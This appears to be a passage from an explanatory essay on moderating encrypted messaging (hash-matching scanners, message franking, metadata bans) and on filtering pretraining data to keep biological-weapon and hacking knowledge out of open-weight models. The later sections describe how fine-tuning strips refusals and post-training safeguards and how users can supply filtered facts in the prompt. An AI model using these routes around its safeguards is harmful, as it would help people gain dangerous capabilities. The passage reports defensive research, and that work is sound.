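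*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes three checks that can be added to systems like Apple's and would let members of the public do some of the verification.

| Check | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups certify the list | These groups approved this exact list | Whether they judged the images well and acted freely |
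| The provider proves that a particular lawful picture is not listed | The scanner is not looking for that picture | Whether it is looking for other lawful pictures |
| Users eventually learn of false matches | An innocent picture of theirs set off the scanner | Who saw the picture before they found out |

The second check works even though the list stays secret. A provider can use cryptography to commit to a hidden list, so that it cannot swap in another one, and then prove a single fact about that list without revealing anything else. A human rights group could ask for proof that a famous photograph of the Tiananmen Square protests is not on the list.

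This check could catch tampering that auditors would miss. Abelson and colleagues warn that someone might alter an abuse image so that it has the same hash as a political picture, then submit it for the list. Auditors who looked at the images would see only abuse, but the provider could not prove that the political picture's hash was absent from the list. The check still depends on somebody thinking to ask about that picture.

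Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. A proof about the current list also cannot stop a parliament from later ordering a different one. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes this point in *Fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023), about the EU's proposed law on child sexual abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". It argues that audits can reveal tampering but cannot restrain lawmakers who want to search for more. It noted that Spain, which then chaired the Council of the EU, saw the law as a route to wider access to encrypted messages. Euronews' *Why the EU’s so-called chat control law* (2026) reports that after the European Parliament approved measures in July 2026, critics again warned of mass surveillance and supporters again rejected the charge.

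The fear of wider searches has a precedent. In 2009 China required computer sellers to supply a program called Green Dam, which officials presented as a pornography filter. According to Abelson and colleagues, it also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam is good evidence that a government can hide political targets in a scanner, but weaker evidence that this would happen with a list run by independent charities, which nobody had tried to put on every phone. Scheffler and Mayer record that even academics who had designed private matching systems were reluctant to see companies deploy them.

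### New security holes

Green Dam also had a bug that let any website a user visited take over the computer. A message scanner would have to process pictures from strangers, and attackers often use such pictures to break into phones. Attackers could also get in through the scanner's update system. French and Dutch police once took control of the update server of Encrochat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, and sent out a version that let them intercept messages. Criminals who did the same to a scanner could reach every phone that had it. Many Android phones no longer receive security updates, so flaws in their scanners would stay unfixed.

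The damage a flaw could do depends on where the scanner runs. Abelson and colleagues distinguish three places. A scanner inside a messaging app has the same access as the app. A scanner in the operating system could in principle read everything on the phone, record passwords and switch on the microphone. Apple chose a position between the two, which would have given its scanner only limited access to the phone.

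Levy and Robinson see nothing unusual in this risk, because the company that writes the messaging app would also write the scanner, and would test and update it like the rest of its code. They dismiss the idea that companies would have to install software written by a government. They also point out that operating systems and antivirus programs already have more access to people's devices than a scanner in an app would have. This is a reasonable answer for a scanner inside a messaging app, since the app already has to open pictures from strangers to display them. It is a weaker answer to the worry about scanners in the operating system, where a new flaw could expose everything.

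The comparison with antivirus software has another weakness. EDRi's *Briefing on the fundamental differences between spam malware filters and CSA detection* (2025) notes that filters for spam and malicious software report only to the user, who can open the spam folder and correct a mistake. Levy and Robinson say that some antivirus and fraud detection tools can incriminate the person using the device. But people normally install antivirus software to protect themselves, and its makers lose customers if it works against them, while nobody would choose a scanner because it can report them.

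### Offenders who change apps

Offenders can avoid a messaging app that scans by switching to one that doesn't. Abelson and colleagues expect motivated offenders to leave and most people to stay where their friends are, so the scanner would mainly check people who have done nothing wrong. Putting the scanner in the operating system would cover every app on the phone, but it would also create the most dangerous kind of security hole.

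The objection applies less to offenders looking for victims, because a small private app that no child uses is of little help to them. Levy and Robinson stress that the risk on a service depends on its features, such as whether adults can search for children they don't know. A scanner on the child's side of a popular app would therefore keep some value even if every group of experienced offenders left. The case for matching known images is weaker here than the case for warning children, because people who trade those images can more easily agree to move to another app.

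### A scanner that never makes mistakes

All these objections concern things that could go wrong. Monteiro, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks opponents of government access to encrypted data have come to rely too much on arguments of this kind. Officials used to say that people had to give up some privacy for security. Opponents replied that weakening encryption makes everyone less secure, which was persuasive because officials wanted security too. But if insecurity is the only problem, the objection no longer applies once somebody builds a secure enough system.

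Monteiro tests this with an imaginary law that requires phone manufacturers to build in a way for police to open any phone they have seized, and forbids police to buy hacking tools. The access requirement makes phones less secure. The ban takes money away from companies that profit from keeping software flaws secret, so manufacturers might hear about more flaws and repair them. If the two effects cancelled out, someone who equates privacy with security would have to say that the law doesn't reduce privacy, even though police could now open every phone they seized. Monteiro considers that a mistake, whatever the law's actual effect on security would be.

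Monteiro finds the same gap in the dispute over Apple. *Bugs in our Pockets* lists many security problems, but he notes that it does not claim Apple's scanner would be less secure than scanning on a server. Its most basic objection is that the scanner would search everyone's private data all the time, without a warrant or any suspicion.

A hypothetical perfect scanner shows how much of the case depends on security. It would flag every listed picture that anyone tried to send, and nothing else. Nobody could trick it, break into it or avoid it. Its list would contain only abuse images, and nobody could change the list. An innocent person's phone would never report anything, and no stranger would look at that person's pictures. None of the objections raised earlier in this debate would apply.

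It matters that the imaginary list cannot change, because if a government could change it, perfect accuracy would make the scanner more dangerous. The scanner would find every copy of a banned leaflet as reliably as it had found abuse images, and at almost no cost. Abelson and colleagues point out that an American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, which forces police to choose their targets. A scanner already on every phone would remove that limit. Improving accuracy therefore doesn't resolve the concern about who controls the list. Resolving it would take a guarantee that the list will never change, which nobody can give.

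Even if the list could never change, one objection would remain, that the scanner searches people whom nobody suspects. Suppose a machine could enter every home at night, look only for stolen goods, and leave no trace unless it found some. Some people would say an honest household loses nothing, while others would say it loses something important because the state checks its rooms every night without a reason. Monteiro leans towards the second view. He finds it intrusive for people to carry a device that treats them as an adversary, and thinks it matters that the search never stops and covers the whole population.

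Monteiro also points out that nobody has a right to keep abuse images private, and that a perfect scanner would reveal nothing else. The objection must therefore be that the phone itself is a private place, much as the law protects communications whatever they contain. He says legal scholars still have to develop a theory of privacy that would explain this. Such a theory would also have to explain why scanning on a company's server is more acceptable, since that too searches people without suspicion. Abelson and colleagues answer that people share what they upload but keep their devices to themselves. Apple's design doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because it would have run on the phone but checked only photos that were about to be uploaded.

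Supporters can accept that this objection has some merit and still think the victims' interests outweigh it. That argument would be hard to resist if the scanner were perfect, but with a real scanner they also have to weigh the missed pictures, the false alarms and the chance that a later government will change the list.

Part of the remaining objection depends on what the scanner does with a match. If it only blocked the listed picture and reported nothing, the objection to reporting users would no longer apply, though the scanner would still check everyone's pictures. The police would also have nothing to investigate, and the sender could try another app.

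## Moderating encrypted messages through user reports and metadata

A provider can wait until a recipient reports a message before reading it, and look for abusive accounts by how they behave, rather than scanning everyone's messages.

Scheffler and Mayer sort moderation methods by what they reveal to the provider. Under "full client privacy", the provider learns nothing that ordinary encrypted messaging would have hidden. A spam filter that runs on the phone and alerts only the phone's owner meets this standard. Under "partial client privacy", the system automatically discloses one class of messages, such as pictures that match a target list, and protects the rest. With user reports, the provider sees a message only if someone in the conversation reports it. Metadata analysis mostly uses records the provider already has.

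Scheffler and Mayer began their search in August 2022 and found 119 relevant papers. Excluding tools for inspecting network traffic, 33% of the designs relied on user reports and 14% used metadata about content, such as file names or the number of copies sent. But Scheffler and Mayer knew of no study that measured how the effectiveness of these methods on encrypted services varies by type of abuse.

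### Message franking

On an unencrypted service, the provider can compare a reported message with its own copy, but an encrypted service has no readable copy, so a user could invent a threat and blame someone else for it. Message franking, which Facebook introduced in 2016 for Messenger's encrypted chats, solves this problem. The name comes from the mark a post office stamps on a letter without opening it.

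Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) sets out the method. It uses a function called HMAC, which computes a short tag from a message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce the right tag, and the tag reveals nothing about the message. Suppose Bob sends Alice a threat, M:

1. Bob's app picks a random number N and computes T = HMAC(N, M). This tag commits Bob to his words, because nobody can in practice find a different message that fits the same tag. The app hides N inside the encrypted message and sends T alongside it.
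2. Facebook cannot read M, but it computes a second tag, R = HMAC(K, T + context). Only Facebook knows the key K. The context includes the sender, the recipient and the time, and the plus sign means that Facebook joins the two pieces of data together. Facebook forwards T and R to Alice with the encrypted message.
3. Alice's app decrypts the message, finds N and recomputes T. If the result differs from the tag Bob sent, the app discards the message without showing it to her.
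4. If Alice reports the threat, her app sends Facebook M, N, R and the context.
5. Facebook computes T from M and N, then uses K to check R. If R is correct, Bob's device sent Alice exactly this message.

Alice cannot frame Bob, because she would need either K or a second message that fits his tag. If Bob sends a false tag to escape a report, Alice never sees the message. According to *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025), a sender could get around this second protection in Facebook's first design, but later designs fixed this. A valid report doesn't show who was holding Bob's phone, and a moderator still has to judge whether the message broke a rule.

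According to a talk abstract on the University of Oxford's website, franking gives Facebook about as much confidence in a report as it has in readable messages on its own servers. Users can also report disappearing messages, and if they report an edited message, Meta can see the earlier versions, according to Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023).

Franking weakens deniability, a feature of many encrypted messaging apps that prevents even the recipient from proving cryptographically to anyone else who wrote a message. Deniability protects a journalist's source, for example, if someone hostile gets hold of the journalist's phone. With franking, messages are no longer deniable to Facebook but remain deniable to outsiders. If Alice showed a newspaper the message and all its tags, the newspaper could confirm that T fits M, but Alice could have invented M and computed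 T herself. Only R connects the message to Bob, and without K the newspaper cannot distinguish R from a random number. Deniability to outsiders therefore depends on Facebook keeping K secret and not vouching for the message.

*On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) describes franking as traceability "cloaked in the veneer of abuse reporting". Franking does give the provider proof of authorship that it would otherwise lack. But Facebook can't use the tags to find everyone who sent a particular leaflet, because each copy has its own random N, which a participant has to hand over.

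Other proposals trace messages further. Scheffler and Mayer describe source tracking, in which Bob writes a message, Alice forwards it to Carol, and Carol's report reveals Bob as the author. Some designs reveal the whole forwarding path. Tracing could help against rumours that spread through many groups, but it exposes people who never wrote to the person who reported the message. A more cautious design reveals a message only after a set number of users have reported it.

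### Reporting a whole conversation

A genuine message can still mislead a moderator. Suppose Alice writes "I got the job!" and then "My grandmother died this morning", and Bob answers "Wonderful news!" If Alice reports only the last two messages, Bob seems to be mocking her. Ordinary franking confirms that both messages are real but does not show that she left one out. Timestamps can't show which message Bob was answering, because he may have replied before the second one reached his phone.

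Namavari and Ristenpart's transcript franking adds a record of the order of messages. For each two-person conversation, the server counts the messages each person has sent and received. Whenever someone's phone sends a message or confirms receiving one, the server issues a tag containing the message's commitment and that person's current counts. A secret key protects the tag against forgery.

In the example, the tag on Bob's reply gives his received count as 1 if he had seen only the news about the job, and 2 if he had also seen the news about the death. The tag on Alice's message about her grandmother shows that it was the second she sent, so a moderator can tell that the first is missing from her report.

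Alice can also include her own messages in her report, because Bob's app has confirmed receiving them in readable form. Earlier franking methods covered only messages the reporting user had received. If one of her messages is private, she can show its place in the conversation without revealing the text. In a group, the server keeps two counters for each member.

Namavari and Ristenpart prove that a user cannot fake the contents or order of a conversation without breaking the underlying cryptography. But Bob could use a modified app that refuses to confirm Alice's messages, so she could not include them in a report. Her app could notice and end the conversation, but it could not prove to a moderator what Bob had done. Keeping counters for every conversation could also be expensive for a large service. Namavari and Ristenpart offer a version that stores the counters on users' phones, but it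 relies on honest users to report anyone who reuses an old counter.

Reports can also put the person who makes them at risk. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) mentions franking designs that hide the reporting user's identity, and others that reveal the accused person's identity only after enough moderators agree.

### Looking for abusive accounts

User reports arrive only after someone has received the abuse, but account behaviour can warn a provider earlier. An account created an hour ago that has already messaged 500 strangers is probably sending spam, whatever the messages contain. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains that the company concentrates on account behaviour and user reports because of encryption. The company also scans information it can read, such as profile photos, for child abuse images.

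In 2019, WhatsApp was banning about two million accounts a month worldwide, three-quarters of them without a user report, according to 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp bans 2M accounts per month, explains the automated tools used* (2019). The company had trained its software on previously banned accounts, and the software caught some new accounts as they registered.

More recent figures come from the monthly reports that Indian law requires. In June 2025 WhatsApp banned more than 9.8 million Indian accounts, about 1.98 million of them before any user complained, according to NDTV's *WhatsApp Suspends Over 9.8 Million Accounts In India In June*. In April 2026 it banned 5,470,958, nearly 1.35 million of them before a complaint, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies*. Bans made before a complaint were therefore about 20% of the total in June 2025 and 25% in April 2026.

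WhatsApp also received 23,596 formal grievances in June 2025 and acted on 1,001 accounts in response. That is far too few to explain the other 7.8 million bans, most of which presumably followed reports made inside the app. A provider can therefore act on a huge scale without reading messages, but these figures don't measure how many bans were correct or how many banned users came back with a new number.

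Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) describes Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about accounts they suspect of preying on children. According to Meta, the companies had shared more than two million signals by the end of 2025, which supported over 350,000 actions against accounts.

These methods require the provider to collect and keep information about its users. Records of who writes to whom can reveal a person's doctor, lawyer or political group. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* reports that WhatsApp shares such records with law enforcement. Signal has almost no such records to share. Metadata can also make innocent people look suspicious, such as someone a stranger has added to a criminal group, and the provider cannot read the messages to check.

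### What providers say works

To compare these methods, Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, sent a survey to 58 people connected with more than 50 organisations. The analysis covers 13 responses from 11 organisations, collected between April and June 2021. The services ranged from a website with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp with two billion, and only some were end-to-end encrypted.

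Pfefferkorn asked providers which methods they used, what metadata they examined, and which abuses users could report. Pfefferkorn also asked them whether automated content scanning, metadata or user reports were most useful for detecting each of 12 kinds of abuse. The table shows how many respondents chose each method for eight of the 12. The remaining respondents didn't know, declined to answer or said the question did not apply.

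| Abuse | Scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other sexual exploitation of children | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Providers clearly favoured scanning only for child abuse images. Even among the nine that scanned content, five chose user reports for harassment and only one chose scanning, so inability to scan does not fully explain the preference for user reports. Pfefferkorn concludes that encryption would harm detection of child abuse images the most, and detection of most other abuse much less.

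The survey's sample is too small for precise comparisons. Three of the 13 respondents ran small sites, and they favoured user reports. Among the ten large providers, four favoured scanning for phishing and malware while three favoured user reports, and metadata led by three to two for misinformation. Many respondents came from Pfefferkorn's professional network, most worked for American organisations, and the survey did not define "most useful". The survey is stronger evidence that providers need different methods for different abuses than that any one method works well.

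Nine providers in the survey used metadata, and all nine looked at internet addresses, account names and how often an account did things such as sending messages. Five examined users' networks of contacts. Eight of the nine used metadata to look for child abuse images, but no provider in the survey considered it the most useful method for finding them. Several providers used it to decide which accounts a human moderator should examine.

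User reports may be more effective if providers improve their reporting tools. Of the 12 providers that accepted reports inside their apps, 11 let users report spam but only eight let them report child abuse images. Pfefferkorn also cites a survey by Thorn, a child protection organisation, in which most minors were confident that they knew how to use reporting tools, but fewer than half had used them to report a potentially harmful encounter. More reports would also bring more mistakes. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were actionable.

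### When nobody wants to report

User reports and metadata are both well suited to detecting spam. A spammer has to message many people, which makes the account conspicuous in the metadata, and most recipients are annoyed enough to report it. Some researchers have proposed requiring a small payment or a little computation for every message, which would hardly affect ordinary users but would burden mass mailers.

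Harassment is harder to find in metadata, since a person who sends one threat a day may look like a friend. But the victim has the message and usually a reason to report it, and franking lets the provider trust the report. Reports are less dependable for grooming, because a child may not recognise the danger or may feel attached to the adult. Meta's *Connect with confidence* says that Messenger uses machine learning to disable accounts that interact inappropriately with children, and that it limits who can message minors.

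When two adults willingly exchange abuse images, neither has a reason to report the other, so franking, which only authenticates reports that users make, cannot help. A small private group that trades such images may also have the same message pattern as a family sharing holiday photos. Scheffler and Mayer add that two determined people can encrypt their files themselves before sending them, which would also defeat a scanner.

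WhatsApp has tried to find such groups anyway. It told Oneindia that it banned 250,000 accounts a month on suspicion of exchanging abuse images, using signals such as group information. But charities found many groups that its automated systems had missed, and several were still active weeks after the charities alerted Facebook, according to NDTV's *WhatsApp's Child Porn Problem*. One group's name strongly hinted at its contents. Outsiders were able to find these groups, but they are much less likely to find a group that admits only people its members know.

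Some people who receive abuse images did not want them. Pfefferkorn cites a small Facebook study in which people who shared such images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage, outnumbered malicious sharers by three to one. Some of their recipients might well report the images if the app made it easy. User reports can therefore replace some of the detection a provider loses when it can no longer scan messages, but they mostly expose careless or outraged sharers and are much less effective against closed groups of offenders.

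Encrypted online storage usually has no unwilling recipient who could report a file, since the person who uploads it is normally the one who downloads it. Similarly, someone who asks a downloaded AI model for an exploit is normally the only person who reads the answer. If that person uses the exploit, the victim can report the attack but probably won't know that a model helped to write it. Someone who receives an abusive AI-generated picture can report it to the messaging provider, which can close the sender's account, but the sender can still use the model to make more.

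## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Nobody can report what people ask a downloaded model, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, and a user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge at all. Developers mainly filter the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that it is hard to remove afterwards.

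The most detailed public experiment concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on differently filtered versions of the same data, then tried to teach them the knowledge that had been filtered out.

### How a filter works

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* takes a collection of documents through six steps:

1. **Define the domain.** The researchers started from papers collected for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test. They had 24,453 papers on subjects such as modifying viruses, and 66,360 on general biology for contrast. The test covers knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless enough to publish.
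2. **Screen cheaply.** A large language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. A program searched about 410 million web documents for them, and 91.58% contained too few to need a closer look.
3. **Classify what remains.** A document with two or more of the terms goes to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads the document in chunks and scores each chunk for how likely it is to be hazardous.
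4. **Drop or replace.** If any chunk scores above a threshold, the document is out. The researchers filled some of the gaps with scientific documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still see a similar amount of science.
5. **Train.** The model learns from the remaining text, starting with random weights.
6. **Test.** The researchers compare it with a model trained on unfiltered data, on both hazardous and ordinary knowledge.

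Filtering this way adds little to the computation needed for training, because a word search needs little computing power and the classifier processes fewer than one document in ten. Even when O'Brien and colleagues used both stages throughout, filtering added 0.83%. Running a larger model to write and label examples for the classifier accounted for about two-thirds of that. A developer needs to create those examples only once, so the percentage should be lower for a bigger model.

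Filtering mistakes are much more expensive to fix. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

### Missed documents and lost ones

Like a scanner on a phone, a filter makes two kinds of error. It misses some hazardous documents, so the model can still learn what the developer wanted to keep out, and it removes some harmless ones, so the model loses useful knowledge. In one test, the list of terms flagged 98.2% of the hazardous documents, but only 44.0% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

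O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. The table shows how much each setting removed from the last stage of pretraining. That stage used 50 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and included a larger share of scientific text.

| Rule for removing a document | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| Two or more listed terms, and a classifier score above 0.5 | 2.02% |
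| Two or more listed terms, and a classifier score above 0.0105 | 4.96% |
| Two or more listed terms | 9.36% |

The middle setting removes a document even if the classifier gives it a very low probability of being hazardous. The harmless documents it removed included a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. It also removed some translation exercises, possibly because the classifier was trained only on English text.

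Removing a basketball article by mistake does little harm to a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Losing legitimate biology is a greater problem, because the papers most similar to weapons research are often about vaccines, gene therapy or tracking epidemics. Filtering smaller pieces of text could reduce this loss. *Deep Ignorance* removes a whole document if one chunk is suspicious, whereas *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filtering single tokens. That could preserve the rest of a long textbook, but the filter must identify exactly which words carry the hazardous knowledge.

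### What the filtered models knew

Each model in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models are small by current standards, but large enough that the one trained on unfiltered data answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

The original test was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four options scores 25%. Three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also built a second test that presents the question with one answer at a time, and counts the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice.

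| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| List of terms alone, in both stages | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| List of terms, with the classifier added in the last stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

Both filtered models did about as badly as random guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they still scored nine or ten points above chance when the options were shown. They may have retained some knowledge or learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

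The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The third model had a higher average, but nearly all of the gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it doesn't show that filtering made the model more capable overall. On an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 44.82%, against 44.92% for the unfiltered model.

The biology scores might also have been low because the filter removed so many exam questions that the models had too little training on them. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 further multiple-choice questions, from which they had removed hazardous biology. Both improved by about two points on the biology test, so the gap between them remained.

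They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology papers that the filter was designed to exclude. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a batch of text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid a safeguard added after training. A plausible reason is that most such safeguards only suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

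This is good evidence that filtering lasts longer, but O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect finding good training material to be harder. Creating the WMDP papers and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting real weapons knowledge would require expertise few people have. Nobody has established how much of this material an attacker would need.

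In addition to filtering the training data, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching a model false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added the rewritten papers to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the model's score on hazardous biology. They suspect that even false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that documents altered one by one did not teach it a consistent set of false beliefs.

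### When the user supplies the knowledge

A model trained on filtered data can still use facts missing from that data if a user pastes a scientific paper containing them into the prompt or connects the model to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The closed-book version gave the model only the question. The open-book version also included the summary, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had removed the facts, but not the general ability to understand a scientific text and answer questions about it. A developer could hardly remove that ability without making the model useless.

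Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. When O'Brien and colleagues added it, the filtered models largely failed the open-book questions too. But when they first fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology and then supplied the summaries, every combination of defences failed.

How much protection filtering offers depends on what the user needs help with. Someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model, so a model that only repeats its contents adds little. A model adds more if the user can't understand the paper, or has to combine 20 papers and work out why an experiment failed. Filtering therefore offers more protection against people who don't know what to look for than against people who already have the literature and want help using it.

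On a hosted service, the same property can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts. A vaccine laboratory could then use the database, while other users would have only the filtered model. The company can control access because the database stays on its servers, but anyone can assemble a database for an open-weight model.

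### Smaller effects at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, with much less success. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and cut several collections of biology-related text by about half.

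To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs similarly on general science and mathematics tests but was trained without this cut. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not lower the scores. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. The researchers concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains. They also suggested that if halving the biology text makes so little difference, an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it.

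Anthropic's result falls between the two. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built six classifiers for the same four kinds of hazard. The simplest searched for names from a list. The most unusual used two language models, one specialised in hazardous text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the other did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the most accurate on artificial test documents but too expensive to run over the entire training collection. The team instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that was almost as accurate.

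They also tried the two in sequence, with Sonnet as a second check. Sonnet had done very well on artificial test documents, but on real training data the combination slightly increased hazardous knowledge, so test scores alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

With the small classifier on its own, the score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on any of the harmless tests. A stricter threshold could remove more, but ordinary chemistry and biology were the first useful subjects to suffer. Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above random guessing:

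reduction = 1 − (filtered score − 25%) / (unfiltered score − 25%)

By the same formula, *Deep Ignorance* achieved reductions of 42% and 50% with the options shown, and 105% and 84% with the options hidden. The 105% figure means that the model scored slightly worse than random guessing. With the options shown, the two projects' results are therefore closer by this measure than by raw score. But their tests are not identical, and Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above random guessing. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what their filter had removed.

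### Why the results differ

The amount of text removed probably explains much of the difference between *Deep Ignorance* and gpt-oss. Suppose 200 documents describe a laboratory technique. A filter that catches 98% of them leaves four, while cutting the collection in half leaves 100, which may be plenty for a large model to learn from. The gpt-oss comparison mainly tests the effect of halving biology data, so it doesn't show what the reused filters achieved on their own.

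Wallace and colleagues' comparison was also less direct. They compared two finished products, whereas the O'Brien and Chen teams each trained otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered data. The two products may differ in many other ways, and those differences could have hidden a modest effect of filtering.

Model size may also matter. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion weights, against 6.9 billion in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models tend to learn more from each document. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. They also ask whether a model could work out hazardous knowledge from harmless documents that pass the filter. If so, filtering could become less effective as models get better at reasoning, even if the filters improve. OpenAI's tests of biological risk included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and explaining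 unexpected results, which require reasoning as well as memory.

Filtering also works better for some kinds of content than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering can produce lasting safeguards, while removing toxic language or a very narrow scientific topic has so far done less. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes four changes to the training data, the first of which used a classifier for unsafe text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models from that project and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones.

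O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because insulting someone requires no specialised facts. A model can learn to be abusive from a handful of examples, or work it out from ordinary descriptions of arguments. But it needs precise information, which appears in relatively few documents, to say which mutations let a particular virus spread through the air. The explanation fits the results so far but remains a hypothesis. Outsiders can't test it properly on commercial models because companies rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it.

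### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), before releasing the model the company removed cyberattack material from its training text and from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. It kept the material on general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking.

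Moonshot also trained a similar version without the cuts, which makes this a better comparison than the one for gpt-oss. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
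| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's model, but would have scored higher without filtering. By Moonshot's own standard of not moving the limits, filtering succeeded. For someone worried about what an attacker can download, the comparison with K3 is more important. The score without filtering was 57.2 points higher than K3's, and filtering removed only 9.5 of those points, about one-sixth, so K3's filtered successor was still a much better hacking tool.

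Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the similar sizes of K3 and K3.1 Pro that the newer model is built on the older one and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot began filtering too late to remove whatever K3 had learned about hacking. *Deep Ignorance* avoided this by training each filtered model from scratch, which is far more expensive for a model with nearly three trillion weights.

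Even a company that trained a new model from scratch would have trouble separating hacking from ordinary programming. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to make the computer run instructions hidden in them. A programmer has to understand the same flaw to avoid or repair it. Security teams often write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a repair has worked.

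A list of suspicious words would also work less well here, because terms such as "memory", "shell" and "injection" are common in everyday programming, whereas "phlebovirus" seldom appears outside biology and medicine. A filter strict enough to remove everything an attacker might find useful would also remove security warnings, bug reports and much of the advice on writing safe code, so the resulting model might write more vulnerable software. Moonshot argues that open models can improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own programs, including old ones that get little attention. A model trained without material on attacks would be poor at that.

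Hacking is also partly a skill that a model can develop through practice. A model finds a flaw to attack in much the same way as it finds an ordinary bug, by reading unfamiliar code, guessing what might go wrong, running a test and trying again. A computer shows within seconds whether an attempt has worked, so the model can learn from trial and error even if no document explains the attack. But many facts in biology come from slow laboratory experiments, and a model can't discover them by running code.

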